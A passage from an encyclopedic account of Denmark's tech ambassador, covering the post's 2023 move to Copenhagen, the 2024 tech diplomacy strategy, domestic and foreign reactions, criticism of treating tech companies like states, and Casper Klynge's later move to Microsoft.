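On 1 August, apparently in 2023, the ambassador moved from California to the ministry in Copenhagen. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had been prime minister when Samuelsen created the post and was now foreign minister, attributed the move to the growing importance of technology in the EU. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, published by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, Engtoft Meldgaard says that the dialogue with American companies had matured enough for her team in Silicon Valley to handle the daily work.

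Basing the ambassador in Copenhagen was a considerable change to the 2017 design. An ambassador who lives near the companies can get to know the people who run them, while one in Copenhagen is closer to the Danish ministries and to Brussels, where governments negotiate the laws the companies have to follow. The move makes sense if Denmark influences the companies mainly through the EU, but it suggests that the ministry had come to see a constant presence in Silicon Valley as less important than Samuelsen and Klynge had.

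The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark published its next strategy, the *Strategy for Tech Diplomacy* (2024), in May 2024. Its four priorities are dialogue with the industry, the governance of new technologies, cooperation on security, and global norms and partnerships. Much of the work under the last three is with other governments. The ministry insisted that tech diplomacy could not be reduced to "a single embassy or office". The tension in Klynge's mandate remained. The ministry still planned to attract foreign investment and help Danish firms export, and it wanted the EU to reduce burdens on business, while also demanding that technology companies do more to protect children and privacy.

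The ministry gave priority to artificial intelligence and quantum technology. On AI, it planned to work for common norms and standards in international organisations and in talks with the leading companies, and to address short-term and long-term risks. It would work with the ministries responsible for AI, which keeps the ambassador in a supporting role. The diplomats present Danish positions abroad and report back what they learn. The ministry also promised to hire a specialist in AI and another in quantum technology, and to improve its diplomats' general understanding of technology. Klynge had set out to transform the ministry seven years earlier, and these plans suggest that much of that work remained.

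Engtoft Meldgaard left in 2026. The ministry's chart of 5 August still listed her as head of Techplomacy, but the one of 21 August lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. By 3 September, Engtoft Meldgaard was a senior executive of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company, according to Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have named a permanent successor. The department had temporary leadership earlier too, when Ditte Bjerregaard, previously the deputy, served as acting ambassador, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*.

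## How Danes, other governments and the companies responded

Samuelsen had named Microsoft in his announcement as one of the companies that mattered more than many countries. Within about two weeks, Marianne Dahl Steensen, who ran Microsoft's Danish office, welcomed the plan for a digital ambassador but wondered about the title. She told Politiken that Microsoft represented an industry and could "hardly be equated with a nation", as NPR (2017) reported.

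### Reactions in Denmark

Jan Stentoft, a professor who studies technological production in Denmark, supported the post as a way to win business. He argued that Denmark had much to offer the companies but was small and had to make itself noticed (McGinty, 2017).

Marcussen, the political scientist who had expected a symbolic appointment, was wary of the plan for much the same reason. He told NPR that Danish diplomacy had been turning towards commerce since the financial crisis, and he saw the post as the culmination of that trend. He said "niche diplomacy" was not new, since other countries had promoted their strengths in health or science, though without appointing ambassadors. He was struck by the timing, because Europeans did not know what to do about Putin, Trump or the refugee crisis, and Samuelsen was offering them a commercial agenda to pursue instead. Rasmus Holm Thomsen, an official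 at the Ministry of Industry and Business, gave this reading some support, telling NPR that his colleagues in the foreign ministry were "heavily engaged in the business agenda".

In The Washington Diplomat's *Denmark’s First-Ever Ambassador to Silicon Valley Tackles Promise and Pitfalls* (2018), Klynge estimated that commercial work took up only perhaps 5 or 10 percent of his time. This is his own estimate and doesn't cover his staff's time. He had about a dozen people in Silicon Valley, four in Copenhagen and three in Beijing, and he was setting up a presence in Nairobi.

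Neither NPR nor McGinty quotes an opposition politician or a trade union, and little else on record shows whether the plan was disputed in parliament. Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that Kofod, the Social Democrat who kept the ambassador post when he later became foreign minister, had said Denmark had been too naive about what technology was doing to society. That sounds like a complaint that the companies had been treated too leniently, rather than an objection to having an ambassador.

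### Interest from Britain and Singapore

The British Labour Party, which lost the June 2017 election, had promised in its manifesto to appoint a digital ambassador. Gadd (2017) reports in *Denmark blazes digital ambassador trail* that the ambassador would liaise with technology companies, promote Britain as a place to invest and help start-ups grow. The proposal shared the commercial aims of the Danish plan but not its concern for privacy or security.

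Peter Ho, senior adviser to the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures, said in a lecture that Denmark was acting almost as if technology were its own country, and that a similar approach would build on Singapore's existing partnerships with foreign cities and regions. McGinty advised the British government to wait and see. He thought a digital ambassador might be worth having if the Danish one improved dialogue between technology companies and the security services, or helped with the shortage of digital skills.

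### The claim to be first

Australia had an ambassador for digital matters before Denmark did. In November 2016, two months before Samuelsen's speech, its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, named Tobias Feakin the country's first Ambassador for Cyber Affairs. His job was to help countries in the region with cyber security, oppose state censorship of the internet and argue for wider access to it. According to SBS, he spent his first weeks meeting regional counterparts and inviting bids for security grants.

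The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, compared the Danish plan with Australia's ambassadors for subjects such as counter-terrorism, the environment and cyber affairs. Some of these ambassadors also worked with groups outside government, but none was so explicitly tasked with liaising with large corporations. In March 2017, McGinty could not tell whether Feakin would deal directly with technology companies.

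Gadd found an even earlier candidate in Ireland, where the film producer David Puttnam had been "national digital champion" since 2012. But Puttnam worked on Ireland's own digital strategy, so his role was not much like that of a diplomat sent abroad.

Denmark can therefore fairly claim the first ambassador whose main job was to deal with technology companies, but not the first ambassador for digital affairs. The post was a new combination of existing elements. Diplomats already talked to companies, and Denmark already had an innovation centre in Silicon Valley. Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, told Aarup that the post builds on the less prestigious role of the science attaché, an embassy official who follows research in the host country. Denmark added the rank of ambassador, an office close to the companies' headquarters, and instructions to discuss politics with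 them as well as investment.

### How far the idea has spread

France appointed an ambassador for digital affairs in November 2017 as part of an international digital strategy that, according to The Conversation, was becoming a focus of French foreign policy. The French approach involved companies but was mostly about rules. Its best-known result was the Paris Call of November 2018, a statement of principles for security in cyberspace. Aarup reports that 51 states, 218 companies and 93 civil society groups signed it, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

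A year after France, Bulgaria named Plamen Russev its Goodwill Ambassador for Digital Affairs. Russev ran a foundation focused largely on technology entrepreneurship, and Aarup concluded that Bulgaria mainly wanted investment. Aarup put Australia, Estonia and Finland in a separate group, whose diplomats worked mostly on national security. Sweden's ambassador looks closer to that group than to Klynge.

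Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen in 2019 that Denmark had inspired Australia, Germany and France to appoint ambassadors for technology. He cannot be right about Australia, since Bishop announced Feakin's appointment before Samuelsen announced the Danish post. His claim about France is more plausible, because France made its appointment two months after Klynge started work, but France was also building its own digital strategy.

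By 2023 the think-tank DiploFoundation counted 63 countries with a presence in Silicon Valley, including 24 of the 27 members of the European Union, according to Nordot. Having a "presence" is a much looser test than having an ambassador to the industry, and some of the 63 were surely there before 2017, as Denmark's innovation centre was. Tech diplomats also work in Beijing, Brussels, Geneva, Barcelona and Bengaluru. Many governments now send people to follow the technology industry, and many have a diplomat for cyber or digital affairs, but far fewer have copied the Danish arrangement of an ambassador who deals mainly with companies. Denmark itself moved its ambassador back to Copenhagen.

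### The objection that companies are not states

Marcussen argued that asking an ambassador to communicate with multinational companies implies that the companies have "the same status as sovereign states". He thought this questionable in principle and in practice, because the public and private sectors follow different logics. The technology journalist Emma Woollacott called the post a "terrible idea" on similar grounds. She thought Denmark was setting a worrying precedent and could have shown that it took technology seriously by hiring people who understood it. She added that relations with the companies were already good, citing Facebook's data centre in Odense.

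Angela-Gabrielle Palmer, a student at the Hertie School in Berlin, was more worried about influence than status. She compared the post to investment treaties that let companies sue governments over decisions that hurt their profits. Many people had opposed new trade agreements for giving corporations this power, and she feared an ambassador would give them another way to influence policy. Romain Pigenel, who had worked on digital strategy under the French president François Hollande, accused Denmark of being too submissive and of treating successful start-ups as nation states.

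Not all critics of the companies draw this conclusion. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the best-known critics, describes the companies as political players in a Semafor interview about her book *The Tech Coup*. She calls Silicon Valley "a hub of politics" that people do not treat as one. Samuelsen began from almost the same observation, but one can accept it and still think that governments should respond with laws rather than diplomats.

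Klynge's appointment gave the companies no rights, and they did not even have to receive him, so the objection is weak as a complaint about legal status. It is still a fair complaint about language, because the Danes invited the comparison with states. In 2018 Klynge told The Washington Diplomat that Denmark was trying to treat the companies in a way comparable to its relationship with a country, although he later denied that they were anything like states.

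Palmer's point about influence is harder to dismiss, because a company can press Denmark through the same channel Denmark uses to press the company. Klynge told The Washington Diplomat that Danes were "pro-light touch" and did not want to overregulate, which would have worried Palmer. But a free-market foreign minister might well have taken that view without an ambassador in California. The objection would be much stronger if Denmark had opposed European rules to protect Klynge's access, but these critics do not show that it did.

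Danish officials have answered that talking to companies and regulating them go together. In an interview with VentureBeat (2019), Klynge argued that governments cannot write good rules for systems they do not understand, so the next fight would be over transparency. He wanted companies to let lawmakers see enough of how the systems work, without having to publish their algorithms. He thought the companies should want this too, because bad regulation would hurt them.

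His successor, Engtoft Meldgaard, was more direct. She told Tech Policy Press that the companies do not have the legitimacy of a country, because nobody can vote them in or out. In a later strategy, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that setting rules for technology remains a political responsibility, however much influence the companies have.

Techdirt's *Denmark Says Tech Giants Affect It More Than Entire Countries* presented the ambassador as an alternative to the European Union's approach of investigating Amazon, Apple and Google for abuses of their power. As an EU member, Denmark did not have to choose between the two. The difference would matter more for a country outside the EU that could only send an ambassador.

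### Whom Klynge could meet

The companies were friendly at first, but Klynge then met what Mountain View Voice called "a wall of indifference", even though he had taken care not to approach them like a regulator. In early 2018, a whistleblower revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly gathered the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Klynge said he still heard executives dismiss the scandal as nothing to do with them.

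He named one exception, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whom he found accessible and willing to work publicly on the industry's problems. David Tarp, a political adviser in the ambassador's office, felt pressure to produce something and said it was up to the staff to prove that the concept worked.

By 2019 Klynge was more blunt about the companies. He told Rubin and Bojesen that some had been open from the first day, but that the arrogance of certain executives had at times shaken him. He had waited nine months to meet a director at one of the largest companies in Silicon Valley, even though he had a list of specific matters that the Danish government considered urgent. He called this a real democratic problem. That autumn VentureBeat, citing The New York Times, asked him why his job was to treat the companies like superpowers.

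Klynge had more success when he worked with other governments. In April 2019 he and his Australian colleague brought together more than 20 countries in San Francisco to discuss cyber security. They then took the ambassadors by bus through Silicon Valley to meet companies including Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Google and the security firm Symantec. Klynge does not say how senior their hosts were, but the group reached more large companies in a morning than some of his requests had in months. He told VentureBeat that Denmark would "never win the fight with the big tech companies" by itself and needed more countries to join it. He wanted India, Ghana and Mexico to take part as well as Europe.

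He also met companies in China. When VentureBeat spoke to him, he was about to see Tencent and several firms working on blockchain and healthcare there. He talked to the Chinese authorities on these trips as well, which made the work closer to ordinary diplomacy.

After leaving the job, Klynge told Politiken that he had found it difficult to have meaningful discussions with the companies, according to The Copenhagen Post. Researchers at the Danish Institute for International Studies were harsher, writing in *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities* that the companies did not want diplomatic relations and that the lack of access to their leaders had damaged Denmark's ambitions. This criticism is more serious than the one about status, because Samuelsen had assumed that the companies would value an ambassador, and some of the most important ones evidently did not.

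### Results and claims

Klynge thought that Silicon Valley had changed a little by late 2019, though "not enough". He told VentureBeat that executives and investors were less averse to the word "regulation", and that companies had begun to publish their own proposals for rules on AI and facial recognition. He was unsure how much of this was for show. He had also noticed more understanding of the EU's data protection law among companies and venture capital firms.

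He attributed the change mainly to the scandals over data and elections, and credited none of it to his office. He expected further progress to depend on pressure from governments, the press, civil society and the companies' own employees. In his interviews with Mountain View Voice, VentureBeat, and Rubin and Bojesen, he never named a product or policy that a company had changed because Denmark asked. The measure of success he gave VentureBeat, the number of countries and companies taking part in the conversation, can rise without any company behaving differently.

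The best-documented results are diplomatic. They include the San Francisco meeting, a joint vision for Europe's digital future that Denmark and France published in 2019, and Denmark's response to a report by a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. Klynge believed that Denmark had clearly influenced the panel's work, but he did not say which ideas were Danish.

Aarup wrote that the business-friendly approach also seemed to be succeeding economically, citing land deals with Facebook, Apple and Google for data centres. But the Apple and Facebook projects began before Denmark had a tech ambassador. Aarup also mentioned a new undersea cable that would more than double Denmark's fibre connections, which explains the interest in Danish land at least as well.

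Bolder claims appeared during Engtoft Meldgaard's years in the post. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of press coverage includes an IT Watch headline from December 2020, a few months after her appointment, in which the ambassador thinks Silicon Valley has understood the message. In an August 2021 Politiken headline, the technology giants say that they listen when Denmark speaks, "right up at the top". If so, access had improved a great deal since Klynge's nine-month wait, but a company can easily say that it listens whether or not it does. In a 2022 Politiken headline, the ambassador credits Denmark with laying the groundwork for the EU's mission in Silicon Valley. This claim concerns influence on other governments, where Denmark's record was already better.

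In December 2023, Zenia Stampe, a Social Liberal member of parliament, asked how far the ambassador had got in ensuring a dialogue that made technology giants meet their responsibilities and operate on fair terms in Denmark. Rasmussen (2023), in *URU alm. del*, replied that the ambassador regularly met representatives of the large companies, raised specific Danish cases and made Denmark's expectations clear. He placed this work alongside the EU's legislation. He did not name any case or say what any company had done about one. Some of those conversations may have to stay confidential, but after six years a minister with a clear success to report would probably have mentioned it.

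### Klynge's move to Microsoft

On 17 January 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it had hired Klynge as vice president for European government affairs, starting on 1 March. He would work in Brussels, lead the company's public policy staff across Europe and report to Brad Smith, the executive he had praised for being accessible. Klynge remained Denmark's tech ambassador until the end of February, about six weeks after the announcement.

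Bjola had told Aarup that it would be interesting to see whether technology companies developed diplomatic capacities. In the same announcement, Microsoft said it was also opening an office to represent it at the United Nations. In Brussels, it now had a former ambassador who knew how at least one European government prepared for meetings with technology companies.

The obvious criticism of Klynge's move to Microsoft is that a government should not lose its chief negotiator to the other side. He had spent two and a half years learning what Denmark wanted from these companies and how hard it was prepared to push. Microsoft's announcement includes no cooling-off period or limits on his contact with Danish officials. Outsiders also cannot tell whether he went easier on Microsoft while he was ambassador. His praise for Smith in 2018 may only mean that Smith was willing to talk to him, which would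 also explain why he liked the idea of working there.

In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, written four months into the job, Klynge said people kept asking him whether the move had been an enormous professional change. He called it largely a continuation, since he had helped governments understand the industry and was now helping Microsoft "understand and support European priorities". He also cited the company's record on social responsibility as one reason for joining. This doesn't answer the criticism about conflicting interests. Explaining Europe to Microsoft may be useful to both, but Microsoft was paying him to look after its own interests when the two disagreed, and he had told Rubin and Bojesen that there was plenty of disagreement.

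Klynge later left Microsoft for the Danish Chamber of Commerce, according to the OECD.
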